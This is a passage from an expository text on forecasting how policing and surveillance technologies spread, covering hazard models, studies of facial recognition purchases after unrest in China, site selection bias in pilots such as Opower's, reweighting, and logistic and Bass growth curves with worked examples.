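In practice, the chance of adoption also changes from year to year. In the lottery study, a state in poor fiscal health with two lottery neighbours and otherwise average traits had a predicted 6.3 percent chance of adopting a lottery in an election year, 1.0 percent in the year after and 3.9 percent in each of the other two years. Its chance of adopting at some point in the four-year cycle was therefore about 14 percent. Applying the election-year figure to all four years would give 23 percent.

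Berry and Berry concluded that neighbours matter more when conditions inside a state already favour adoption. That is plausible, but their equation had no interaction term. The result follows largely from the shape of the probit curve, on which the same influence from neighbours raises a very small probability less than a moderate one. The hazard model has the same property. Where the law forbids a system, the probability of adoption will stay near zero however many neighbours buy it, and the analyst should usually leave such a place out of the risk set until the law changes.

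To forecast with the model, an analyst estimates the weights from past years, calculates each remaining place's chance of adopting next year, and uses those chances to draw a random set of adopters. These adopters raise *N* for their neighbours in the following year, and the cycle repeats until the closing date. Repeating the whole run many times gives a range of outcomes and a probability for each named place. The weak point is *a(t)*, because past data give its values only for past years. The analyst has to assume the future values, and a new grant programme or a court ruling could make that assumption badly wrong.

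### Clusters without influence

Adopters can easily cluster on a map without influencing one another, even though the cluster looks like evidence of influence. For example, two regions might have 50 cities each, with no city paying attention to any other. In the first region, a state grant gives each city a 20 percent chance of adopting each year. In the second, there is no grant and the chance is 2 percent. After three years, about 24 cities in the first region and 3 in the second would have adopted.

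The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If cities copy one another, the 24 adopters will make cities across the border more likely to adopt, and growth can continue after the grant ends. If the grant explains everything, the other region will stay at 2 percent a year, and growth in the first will slow sharply when the money runs out. To tell the explanations apart, Berry and Berry put internal traits and neighbours into the same equation. If similar conditions were the real cause, the apparent effect of neighbours should shrink towards zero once the model accounts for those conditions, but it can only account for conditions that somebody has measured.

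A shared shock causes the same confusion, and body-worn police cameras in the United States are an example. National attention grew after a federal judge recommended them for New York's police in 2013 and an officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown in 2014. In *Understanding Body-Worn Camera Diffusion in U.S. Policing*, Nix, Todak and Tregle (2020) studied which departments had adopted the cameras. In spring 2018 they wrote to 2,496 municipal police chiefs, sampling equally from four sizes of department, and used replies from 665 police executives, a response rate of 27 percent.

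The estimated share of municipal departments using the cameras, weighted for department size, was 47 percent, plus or minus about eight percentage points. Among departments with 100 or more officers, it was 64 percent. A federal survey had already put the share at nearly half in 2016, so the new estimate cannot show whether the cameras were still spreading.

Region was the most consistent predictor. In all four size groups, southern departments were more likely to use cameras than northeastern ones, after allowing for population, crime, racial make-up and politics. Nix and colleagues suggest that stronger police unions in the Northeast might explain this, but they had no data on unions. State law is another possible explanation. South Carolina passed a law on body cameras after an officer shot Walter Scott in 2015, and all nine respondents from the state used them. But the law applied only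 to departments that could get outside funding, and the results were much the same without those nine.

Neither the state's rate of police shootings nor the city's rate of violent crime clearly predicted camera use. Shootings may still have contributed to the cameras' spread, because one that made national news could have put pressure on departments even in states with few police shootings. The shooting rates also came from 2015 to 2017, too late to have influenced the quarter or more of departments that had cameras by 2014. And each analysis covered only 113 to 157 departments, so the survey could have missed moderate effects.

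The questionnaire asked whether a department used cameras but not when it started. Without dates, nobody can tell whether southern departments copied one another, responded to the same laws or bought from the same salespeople. Suppliers were active, since the two largest manufacturers reported in 2015 that they had sold cameras to 41 percent of US departments.

Several kinds of data would help separate influence from similarity. Adoption dates come first, because one place can influence another only if it decides early enough for the second to notice and buy. If places with no contact all adopt within the same few months, a common shock is more likely. Measures of need, such as crime or budget pressure, should date from before the purchase. It also helps to compare neighbouring towns that belong to different police networks or buy from different suppliers. If influence spreads through a police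 network, a town's adoption should follow that of distant members of its network more closely than that of a neighbour outside it.

Documents can supply direct evidence. Council minutes may mention a visit to another city, and a procurement notice may give a riot or a burglary wave as the reason for buying. Interviews are less reliable after many years because, as Berry and Berry point out, the officials who made early decisions have often left, and those who remain may misremember. The best evidence comes from an event that affects some places but not similar ones, more or less by chance.

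### Unrest and facial recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the weather as an event of that kind to study whether local unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest.

The researchers took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events coded from news reports. They then searched nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those won by any of 7,837 Chinese firms that produce facial recognition. Public security bodies, which included police forces, border units and some "smart city" offices, had signed 28,023 of these contracts. Because the researchers identified contracts by the supplier's business, some may have been for products other than facial recognition. They analyzed the data by quarter for 344 prefectures, the level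 of government below the province.

Beraja and colleagues compared each prefecture with itself at other times, because restless prefectures may be richer or larger than quiet ones. They also removed changes common to the whole country in each quarter and controlled for local output, population and government revenue. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.20 standard deviations higher. That means about 18 additional incidents went with roughly 0.7 additional contracts, so a single protest would change a forecast very little. The average prefecture had 2.4 incidents and 1.7 contracts a quarter.

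Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, rose most in the quarter after it and then fell back, which fits a response to unrest. But something else, such as a factory closure, could have caused both the unrest and the spending. Weather helps address this problem because, on a day when protests are breaking out in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city go out, and it has no obvious direct connection with police budgets. The team used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere that day. Using only the part of unrest that these predicted, they estimated an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24, so the lower figure of about 0.20 is safer for a forecast.

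Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. These changes suggest that the police bought the software to use it, not just to impress their superiors.

The evidence that the purchases worked is good but weaker. Police buy more facial recognition where they expect trouble, so Beraja and colleagues could not rely on comparing unrest before and after a purchase. They tested whether weather that usually makes unrest more likely had less effect in prefectures that had already bought more of the technology. The effect was about a quarter smaller with purchases one standard deviation higher, and smaller by half or more with both software and cameras. Cameras without the software made no clear difference.

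Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have this effect, which counts against the idea that well-run or technically advanced prefectures were calmer anyway. Past unrest did not have this effect either. But the purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, and police that bought more software may also have changed their tactics in ways that don't appear in the contracts.

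If unrest drives purchases, the system's spread depends on where unrest occurs next, so a forecaster has to predict the unrest first. Suppose, with invented figures, that a prefecture has a 4 percent chance of making its first purchase in a quiet year and a 12 percent chance in a year after unrest. If one prefecture in ten has unrest, the average chance is 4.8 percent, and if three in ten do, it is 6.4 percent. Recent unrest is some guide, because prefectures with more of it in one quarter tended to have more in the next. But if the systems suppress unrest, they also remove one of the reasons for buying more.

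The published effect cannot be used directly in a hazard model because Beraja and colleagues counted contracts, including repeat purchases by prefectures that already had the technology. They therefore measured how heavily police buy more than how many places adopt. Their results also would not reveal influence between prefectures, which may be substantial. They did not test whether a purchase in one prefecture led its neighbours to buy, and by removing changes common to the whole country, they would have missed any tendency for unrest in one city to alarm police everywhere.

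Unrest in one place may also affect buyers far away through its effect on suppliers. After a firm won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent high unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 percent. Its likelihood of starting to export tripled, though from a low base. Researchers found only 176 export deals among all 7,837 firms.

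### Which countries import surveillance

Some of the same economists studied the international market in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They found that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than other countries. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import it, and more likely to buy it from China. They are especially likely to import it from China after domestic unrest, which matches the pattern inside China.

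In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues found no similar tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies in AI imports from the United States, or in imports of other advanced technologies from China. General trade ties with China therefore seem unlikely to explain the result. The Brookings Institution's summary, *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, adds that the tendency to buy facial recognition from China is strongest in countries that lack domestic AI investment or are experiencing unrest.

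The imports coincide with declines in the quality of a country's institutions, but that does not show that the technology caused the declines. A government already weakening its courts and press may buy surveillance technology as part of the same effort. The cause matters less for forecasting adoption than for judging harm, since the decline can be a useful warning sign either way.

Trade records also leave out what governments buy at home. A country with a strong AI industry can equip its police without importing anything, so a ranking by imports would place it too low. An analyst forecasting use in such a country would need domestic procurement records as well.

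## Correcting pilot results for favourable sites and extra effort

The reasons a place goes first can also affect how well a system works there. A city with spare money and a determined police chief is more likely than most to run a pilot, and more likely to run it well. Even if evaluators measure its results correctly, the next fifty cities may get much less from the same system. This matters for a forecast because officials elsewhere look at pilot results when deciding whether to buy, and cities that are disappointed with a system may use it little or give it up.

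Site selection bias arises when the places that try a programme differ from the rest in ways that affect its results. If police test live facial recognition at a station where wanted people pass every hour, the number of arrests there will be a poor guide to how many to expect in a quiet town.

Pilot effort is the extra money, staff or attention that a trial gets and a general rollout will not. Suppose a police force gives a trial enough officers to stop everyone the software matches with the watchlist. If later sites have officers for only one match in three, arrests per deployment will fall by about two-thirds, even though the software is as accurate as before. A pilot's effect can also fade as the novelty wears off. Thieves might avoid a street in the weeks after cameras go up, then come back once they see how rarely officers stop anyone.

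A weak comparison makes the result wrong even for the pilot site. A council that only compares burglaries before and after it installs cameras credits the cameras with the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as the arrest of a prolific burglar.

### Ten sites used to predict 101 others

The best evidence on the size of site selection bias comes from outside AI and policing, from a programme to reduce household electricity use. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied letters that the company Opower sent to American households for their electricity suppliers. The letters compared a household's electricity use with its neighbours' and gave tips for saving. By February 2013, 58 utilities had started 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. In each trial, households were randomly assigned to receive the letters or not, and the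 saving was the difference in electricity use between the two groups.

The Opower trials are useful here more for their design than their subject. Opower sent much the same letter everywhere and had a proper control group at every site, so differences in results mostly reflect differences between places. Nothing similar exists for police technology. For example, Lum and colleagues found only two randomised experiments on licence plate readers.

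Allcott used only the results of the first ten trials, which provided data on about 508,000 households, to predict savings in the next 101. Savings were larger in homes that had electric heating, a pool or more floor space, or that used more electricity than their neighbours. Allcott adjusted the early results for these traits in two ways. The linear method added or subtracted savings according to how the average home at the later sites differed from the average home at the early ones. The reweighting method gave some early households more weight than others so that their average traits matched those of the later sites.

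| First-year saving in electricity | Percent |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, actual | 1.67 |
| Next 101 sites, predicted by the linear method | 1.92 |
| Next 101 sites, predicted by reweighting | 1.66 |
| Next 101 sites, actual | 1.26 |

The predictions were about 50 and 30 percent too high, far more than chance could explain. In a nationwide programme, they would have overstated the first year's savings by $920 million and $560 million.

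The linear method did worse than making no adjustment. It raised the prediction mainly because 28 percent of homes at the later sites had electric heating, compared with 12 percent at the early ones, and electrically heated homes had saved about one percentage point more. That correction was reasonable, but other differences between the sites had a larger effect in the opposite direction. There was also no correlation between predicted and actual savings across the 101 sites.

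Allcott also estimated the saving without a control group, by comparing the same households before and after the letters began and adjusting for the weather. This gave 2.92 percent at the first ten sites, when the true saving was 1.67 percent. The error was two to three times as large as the error from applying the early results to later sites. A randomised trial at other sites was therefore a better guide than a before-and-after comparison at the site itself, so an unusual site is not enough reason to discard a good trial.

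### Why the early sites did better

Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten, starting with people they knew, according to an earlier version of the paper, Allcott (2012). Neither they nor the utilities knew much about where the letters would work best, so there was little deliberate selection of promising utilities.

The utilities that signed up early tended to have richer and more environmentalist customers, who also responded more to the letters. For-profit utilities mostly waited until others had reported good results or until states tightened their energy-saving rules. Their customers saved about half a percentage point less than customers of cooperatives and other non-profit suppliers, perhaps because they took less notice of what the company sent them.

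Utilities chose more deliberately among their own customers. Many started with the households that used the most electricity and had the most to save, then extended the programme to others later. On average, each further site at the same utility saved 0.09 percentage points less than the one before.

Fading novelty does not explain the gap, since all the figures cover a site's first year and savings tended to grow as a programme went on. Allcott found no sign that Americans in general had become less responsive over those years, but could not completely rule it out. The recorded traits of the utilities explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

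Running more pilots corrects for favourable sites only slowly when similar places keep volunteering. A running average of the Opower results, taken in the order the sites joined, would have stayed well above the true average for all 111 sites until the last 10 to 30 were added. Randomly chosen sites would have given a better estimate with far fewer trials.

The fall of about a quarter from Opower's early sites to its later ones applies only to those letters. Pilots can also understate later results. Allcott notes that innovative organisations may already have other good programmes in the same area, which leaves less for a new one to add. For example, a police force with thousands of cameras and a team of analysts might gain less from facial recognition than a force with neither.

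### How China chooses its test sites

When a national government runs the pilots, politicians' careers can influence the choice of sites and the effort put into them. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) studies the trials that Chinese ministries have run since 1980 before deciding whether to extend a policy to the whole country. They found that most trials took place at favourable sites, that local politicians made efforts during trials that did not continue in the national rollout, and that the central government did not fully allow for either.

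The working paper Wang and Yang (2021) uses a database of 633 experiments that the researchers compiled from 19,812 government documents. The subjects range from carbon trading to crop insurance, so the results describe how Chinese ministries test policies in general, not surveillance in particular. They are still a useful starting point for trials with a similar structure, such as the social credit model cities.

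Wang and Yang classified the sites by comparing the places in each trial with places outside it, using economic output per person in the year before the trial began. If a province had picked the counties or cities, they compared those only with others in the same province. The test sites were richer on average in 80.7 percent of the experiments, whereas random choice would have produced around 50 percent. The difference was statistically significant at the 10 percent level in 50.5 percent of the experiments, about five times the share expected from random choice.

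Policies sometimes work better at richer sites, as happened in one large trial. Between 2003 and 2013, the government let more than 1,100 counties deal directly with their province on budgets instead of going through the city-level government. The first counties to take part were much richer than the rest. Richer counties grew faster under the reform, while poorer ones did worse. Wang and Yang estimated that extending it to every county would have had no net effect on growth. An analyst looking only at the early counties would have missed this.

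China's test sites tend to be in richer places, although its planning commission officially wants them to be "fairly representative". Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this tilt to officials' careers and connections. Cities joined more experiments when their leaders had better prospects of promotion, and a ministry assigned 29 percent more experiments to a province after someone who had worked there became minister.

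Ministries also tended to avoid places with recent social or political unrest. Beraja and colleagues found the opposite pattern in police purchases, where unrest led to more facial recognition. A ministry could therefore test a policing system in calm, rich cities and learn little about how it works in cities with unrest, where police most want it.

### Extra spending during the trial

Wang and Yang used county budgets to measure pilot effort. They matched each pilot to one of six categories of spending, such as infrastructure or farming, and tested whether spending in that category rose during the pilot, compared with the county's other categories and with the same category in other counties. Spending rose by about 5 percent, and by more where local leaders had stronger hopes of promotion. When a policy went national, the counties that had not been in the pilot did not raise their spending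 in the same way.

Five percent is modest, but it may understate the extra effort, because budgets do not record the hours a mayor spends on a project or whether a department sends its best staff. Local politicians had a strong motive to make the experiments succeed. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22 percent higher chance of promotion, an advantage not seen after failed ones.

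Wang and Yang tested whether the central government corrected for such advantages by looking for luck that could improve a trial's results without making the policy any better. Counties earn money by converting farmland for building, and how much they earn depends partly on how steep their land is and on national interest rates. When these factors doubled a participating county's land revenue in a given year, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. When the local leader changed during the trial and the new leader's career incentives were one standard deviation stronger than the old leader's, the chance of national adoption rose by 7.1 points. For comparison, about 54 percent of the experiments eventually became national policy.

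A government that fully corrected for luck and ambition would have shown neither pattern. The evidence about the sites is weaker because, although experiments in richer places were more likely to be adopted nationally, they may have differed from the others in ways that Wang and Yang did not measure.

Wang and Yang estimated that a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74 percent smaller in the rest of China than at the trial sites. That drop is far larger than Opower's, but part of it may be chance. Growth is a noisy measure, and the comparison includes only policies that the government extended, some probably because their trial results had benefited from chance. The estimate doesn't justify cutting every Chinese pilot result by three-quarters, but an analyst would be unwise to expect the full effect elsewhere.

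### More likely to spread, less likely to repeat its results

If a pilot's results are inflated by a favourable site or extra effort, a forecaster should raise the estimate of how likely the system is to spread and lower the estimate of how well it will work when it does. The officials who decide on an extension see the reported results, so a forecast of their decision should use those results with little correction. A forecast of what happens afterwards, including how heavily places use the system and whether they keep it, should use the corrected results.

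Allcott gives an example from medicine, drawn from work by the physician David Wennberg and colleagues. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation on hardened arteries in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The operation did relatively well, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and for some patients drugs might have been the better choice. Someone forecasting from the trial results would have been right that the operation would spread, but too optimistic about how patients would fare at an ordinary hospital.

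### Reweighting a sample of places

Favourable sites also distort estimates of how many places will adopt a system. Suppose a country has 20 rich places, each of which will adopt the system with probability 0.6, and 80 poorer places, each of which will adopt it with probability 0.1. An analyst doesn't know these figures and estimates them from a sample in which 80 percent of the places are rich, because rich places run most of the pilots and answer most of the surveys.

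| Type of place | Share of the country | Share of the sample | Chance of adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Poorer | 80% | 20% | 0.1 |

The average in the sample is:

> 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

To reweight it, the analyst keeps the adoption rate for each type of place but uses the country's mix instead of the sample's:

> 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

This simple correction lowers the forecast from 50 places to 20. It is worth making whenever the sample contains both types of place and somebody has recorded each place's type.

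Reweighting works badly with a small sample. In a sample of ten places, only two would be poorer, and they would have to represent 80. The reweighted forecast would be 12 percent if neither adopted the system and 52 percent if one did.

Even a large sample will not help if the trait that matters is unrecorded. Suppose that 16 of the 80 poorer places have a police chief who is keen on technology, and that these adopt with probability 0.4. The other 64 adopt with probability 0.025. The average for poorer places is still 0.1, so the right forecast for the country is still 20 percent. But the supplier offered its pilots to friendly chiefs, so every poorer place in the sample has one. The analyst sees poorer places adopting at a rate of 0.4 and calculates:

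> 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44

Reweighting lowers the forecast from the sample's raw average of 56 percent, but the result is still more than twice the true figure. The analyst could not detect this error from the data, because the sample now matches the country exactly on wealth. The Opower predictions failed in much the same way. After Allcott matched the early households to the later sites on heating, pools, floor space and relative electricity use, the early sites still differed from the later ones in ways those four traits did not capture.

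An analyst who suspects that an unrecorded trait affects adoption can give a range. If poorer places outside the sample might adopt at between a tenth of the observed rate and the full rate, the forecast for the country runs from about 15 to 44 percent, which is wide but includes the right answer.

*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) formalises this approach for experiments at a few sites. It starts from the problem that sites often differ in more ways than there are sites. For example, one pilot city might have neither a grant nor a keen chief, while another has both and recovers 12 percentage points more of its stolen cars as a result. Even with data on more cars, nobody could tell from these two cities how much of the difference is due to the grant, so nobody could predict what a town with a grant and an ordinary chief would achieve.

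An assumption can narrow the possibilities. If neither the grant nor the chief can plausibly add more than 10 points, each must add at least 2, so the grant is worth between 2 and 10. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range, so readers can see which assumption the conclusion depends on. The calculation for the two cities assumes that the effects of the grant and the chief add up, which would be wrong if a grant were useful only to a keen chief. Treating the combination as a further trait allows for this, but it widens the range unless another assumption limits the combination's effect.

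### Questions to put to a pilot report

These problems suggest four questions to ask about any pilot report, whether it is a supplier's brochure or an official evaluation of a trial like Croydon's facial recognition pilot.

**Who chose the site, and which places turned it down?** A list of refusals shows how unusual the volunteers are. When evaluators of an American job training programme asked 200 centres to take part in randomised trials, only 16 eventually agreed. A World Bank blog post on Allcott's study recommends routinely comparing a trial's participants with the population the programme is meant for. If a report has no such comparison, a reader can often make a rough one from public figures on population, income and crime.

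Researchers can choose a favourable site in good faith. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, found that a very small pilot can do the most good by testing a single promising group, because a tiny mixed sample may be too noisy to detect a real benefit. With a large budget, a representative sample is best. Their main case assumes that a second trial follows before anyone adopts the programme, so a small pilot at a favourable site is less worrying if a broader trial comes next than if a national contract does. For larger trials, *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) urges funders to state in advance what might stop the results from applying elsewhere, and to choose sites with that in mind.

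A forecaster needs to know who paid for the pilot's staff and equipment. If a supplier lent engineers or a ministry paid for overtime, the forecaster also needs to know whether later sites will get the same help. If they won't, the result per officer or per pound is a better guide than the headline total. The payer may also have an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to look for figures the pilot report leaves out.

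A pilot's effect is best measured against a randomised control group. Similar streets or towns without the system are a weaker but useful substitute if the evaluators picked them before seeing the results. A before-and-after figure alone deserves little weight, and even adding a comparison group can fail to remove its error. In the Opower trials, adding average electricity use at other utilities in the same state barely improved the before-and-after estimate, lowering it from 2.92 to 2.88 percent.

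The most informative figures come from about a year after the extra staff leave, when officers have gone back to their usual work. These include how many hours the system still runs, how many of its alerts anyone follows up and whether the local budget now pays for it. Losing a sponsor can matter as much as losing staff. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, found that the rate at which Chinese localities adopted a policy fell by about 40 percent as soon as the politician who had created it left. If a report covers only the months when the extra staff were present, the forecaster should usually expect weaker results elsewhere, though early results can also look too poor because the team is still learning to use the system.

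## Fitting growth curves to early adoption

An analyst with yearly counts of adopters can easily fit an S-shaped curve to them and extend it into the future. Early counts contain little information about the ceiling, the level at which adoption stops growing. A ten-year forecast may therefore depend mostly on the ceiling the analyst assumed, even though the curve often fits the early counts very well.

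### The logistic and Bass curves

The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic:

> P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + b·t))

- *P(t)* is the number or share of places that have adopted by time *t*.
- *K* is the ceiling.
- *b* is the rate, which determines how steeply the curve climbs.
- *a* positions the curve on the calendar. For a given rate, a larger *a* means an earlier start.
- *e* is a constant, about 2.718.

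At any moment the number of adopters, P, grows by b × P × (K − P)/K a year, where b is the growth rate, K is the eventual number of adopters, and (K − P)/K is the share still to come. Growth is fastest when P reaches half of K, and the second half of the curve mirrors the first. Dividing growth by the number of places left, K − P, gives the adoption hazard, b × P/K, which is roughly the chance that a remaining place adopts within a year. With a rate of 0.5, that chance is about 1 percent when 2 percent of the eventual adopters have the system and about 25 percent when half of them do.

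Read literally, the logistic means that places adopt only because others have. The marketing scholar Frank Bass relaxed this in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which tested a second curve on sales of eleven household products. In yearly form, the Bass model is:

> new adopters in year t = [ p + q · N(t−1)/M ] × [ M − N(t−1) ]

- *N(t−1)* is the number of adopters at the end of the previous year.
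- *M* is the ceiling.
- *p*, the coefficient of innovation, is the part of the hazard that does not depend on other adopters. A national grant or a supplier's advertising would raise it.
- *q*, the coefficient of imitation, determines how much the hazard rises as others adopt.

The first bracket is the adoption hazard and the second is the number of places yet to adopt. In an invented example with a ceiling of 1,000 agencies, a *p* of 0.01 and a *q* of 0.5, ten agencies adopt in the first year and about 15 in the second. Once 500 have adopted, 130 more follow in the next year, but after 900, only 46 do. If *p* is zero, the model reduces to the logistic. If *q* is smaller than *p*, the first year brings the most adopters, which might suit an emergency measure.

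*The Bass Model*, a technical note for marketing students by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, says the basic model assumes that the ceiling stays constant, that everyone can influence everyone else, and that influence always favours adoption. The last assumption can easily fail for police technology, since a wrongful arrest in one city may put other cities off. Neither curve can fall, so both also leave out places that give up a system.

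A logistic curve can fit adoption data well even if places do not copy one another. *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) reports that economists first used the logistic because it matched their data. The economist Edwin Mansfield explained the curve by contagion in 1961, but David preferred models in which adopters are fully informed and delays have other causes. For example, the price of a camera system might fall steadily while departments decide independently. Total adoption would follow an S-curve if the largest departments could justify the cost first, then the many mid-sized ones, and finally the few very small ones.

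### Hybrid corn, region by region

Ryan and Gross had studied the adoption of hybrid corn in two Iowa communities. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), the classic study of uneven regional adoption, fitted a separate logistic curve to each of 31 American states and 132 farming districts, using the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed. Each curve summarized an area's history in three numbers: a starting date, a growth rate and a ceiling. Griliches defined the starting date as the point when adoption reached 10 percent of the ceiling. Four of the states show how much these numbers varied. The time from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling is 4.39 divided by the growth rate.

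| State | Start | Rate | Years from 10 to 90 percent of ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 0.59 | 7.4 | 90% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Hybrid corn started spreading in Georgia twelve years later than in Iowa, and it spread more slowly. A forecaster who applied Iowa's curve from Georgia's starting date would have expected hybrids on 90 percent of Georgia's corn land a little over four years later. Georgia's own curve gives about 39 percent at that point.

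Griliches explained the starting dates mainly by supply. Breeders had to develop hybrids for each region's climate and pests, and the South had no good ones until the mid-1940s, so it made little sense to call southern farmers slow. Seed companies first entered areas where corn was densest and selling cost least. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports a correlation of about 0.7 between an area's market density and the order of entry, or 0.9 without the Southeast, where research came late and some states obstructed outside companies. One district in south-eastern Pennsylvania started before all its neighbours because it had more corn, and hybrids then spread outwards from it.

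The rate depended largely on profit. Hybrids raised yields by about 15 to 20 percent almost everywhere, so farmers gained more bushels per acre on good land than on poor land. Yield per acre before hybrids and average corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in rates between states. They also accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in ceilings between states, but only 39 percent between districts. Where the average gain was small, some farmers would have lost money by switching.

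An analyst of AI control systems can ask the same three questions about each region: when agencies there could first buy and lawfully use the system, how much a typical agency gains from it, and how many gain enough to adopt it. The second question is harder to answer for a police department than for a farm. Crime rates did not differ between agencies with plate readers and those without, so the gain would have to include grants and political credit, which are difficult to measure.

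Regional curves also avoid a problem with national ones, which can understate how fast adoption moves once it starts. Seven of the nine Illinois districts for which Griliches fitted curves had rates above 0.9, but the rate for the state as a whole was 0.79. The districts started at different times, so the state total climbed more gradually than most districts did. A national curve for a police technology could likewise make its spread look slow even if adoption is fast in each region once it starts.

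The study is better evidence on why regions differ than on how well curves forecast. Griliches chose each ceiling by eye, trying values until the transformed data formed a straight line, and then fitted the curve to the stretch from about 5 to 95 percent of that ceiling. Nobody could have done this in 1937, because the later adoption data did not exist yet. The excellent fit may also be partly due to adjustments in the data, because federal officials had told state statisticians to adjust doubtful figures with a growth curve. Griliches read their correspondence and thought the effect was small.

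Better hybrids or better markets for corn could also raise the ceilings. The 1957 curves levelled off at 53 percent in Louisiana and 60 percent in Mississippi, but three years later Griliches wrote that the South was still moving towards 70 to 80 percent. Looking back in Griliches (1998), *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, he was not entirely happy with a curve that depended only on time. He had also tried a model in which adoption responded directly to profitability, as hybrids improved and their price fell.

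### Similar counts with different ceilings

The trouble with early data is easiest to see in an invented case. Of 1,000 agencies, 20 have a system at year 0. Curve A has a ceiling of 1,000 and a rate of 0.50. Curve B has a ceiling of 500 and a rate of 0.53. Putting the 20 starting agencies into the logistic formula gives:

> A(t) = 1,000 / (1 + 49·e^−0.50t)
>
> B(t) = 500 / (1 + 24·e^−0.53t)

The 49 and the 24 are the ratios of future adopters to current ones (980 to 20 and 480 to 20).

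| Year | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 53 | 54 |
| 3 | 84 | 85 |
| 4 | 131 | 129 |
| 5 | 199 | 185 |
| 6 | 291 | 250 |
| 10 | 752 | 447 |

The curves differ by two agencies after four years and by about 305 after ten. The ceiling affects growth only through the share of eventual adopters that have not yet adopted. At the start that share is 98 percent on curve A and 96 percent on curve B, so a slightly higher growth rate on curve B is enough to offset the early effect of a ceiling half as high.

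Real counts have errors, which make the two curves even harder to tell apart. The federal plate reader survey has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, or 20 agencies in 1,000. With that margin, the gap between the curves would still be too small to detect in year 5 and would become detectable in year 6, when curve B has already reached half its ceiling. The survey could not even rule out a ceiling of 250 agencies. A curve with that ceiling and a rate of 0.63 passes through 35, 59, 91 and 130 agencies in the first four years and reaches only 245 by year 10.

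### Why early estimates drift

With real data, early fits tend to underestimate the ceiling and *p* and overestimate *q*. Van Den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations and refitted it as they added later observations. On average, when the number of adopters had grown by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling was about 5 percent higher, *q* was about 10 percent lower and *p* was about 15 percent higher. An analyst who estimated a ceiling of 600 from data ending at 300 adopters could expect to raise it to about 630 once there were 330.

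Some of the drift could have come from the Bass model being wrong for those products. To check, Van den Bulte and Lilien created artificial data from the model and added noise. The estimates drifted by about the same amounts, so the method produced errors even when the model was right. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling and *p* could each be 20 percent too low, and *q* 30 percent too high. The bias was worse with noisier data, fewer observations and a last observation further from the true ceiling, all of which are normal for a new police technology.

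Fitting a growth curve to early adoption data makes imitation look too strong and the ceiling too low. In many published studies, the estimated ceiling was close to the number of adopters in the last year of data, which implied that diffusion was about to end. For six innovations, adding free parameters made the estimates drift more, because the data were already too thin for the simple model. Van Den Bulte and Lilien concluded that the problem was large enough to cast doubt on long-term forecasts from models of this type.

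Routinely adding a quarter to every estimated ceiling to correct for this would be a mistake. A follow-up study, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates could drift in opposite directions depending on whether growth was skewed towards the early or the late years. Nobody can observe the direction of the skew until the curve is well advanced.

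### Getting the ceiling from elsewhere

Because the counts are a poor guide to the ceiling, Lilien and colleagues advise estimating it separately, for example from a survey of long-term buying intentions, and using the counts only to estimate *p* and *q*. For a public system, a better starting point is a list of the agencies that may lawfully use it, are large enough to need it and could pay for it after any grant ends. If only 500 of the 1,000 agencies meet these conditions, curve B becomes much more plausible than curve A. The list needs revising when the law or the price changes. For example, cheap software that turns existing cameras into plate readers could add thousands of small departments that would never have bought a dedicated device.

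Analysts can estimate a plausible rate of adoption from similar technologies that have already spread. Because these are all successes, Lilien and colleagues recommend allowing for the chance of failure, though they concede that little is known about how failed products sell. Suppose an analyst uses earlier police technologies to forecast 600 adopters in ten years, but sees a 40 percent chance that the new system never gets beyond its first 20. The average forecast is 0.6 × 600 + 0.4 × 20, or 368. Since 368 is an unlikely result, it is more useful to report the two outcomes and their probabilities.

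The analyst can also test a method by withholding the latest years of data. Lum and colleagues' plate reader figures for larger American agencies allow a small test. The three forecasts below use only the shares for 2006 (8 percent) and 2009 (23 percent) and treat each as a year-end figure.

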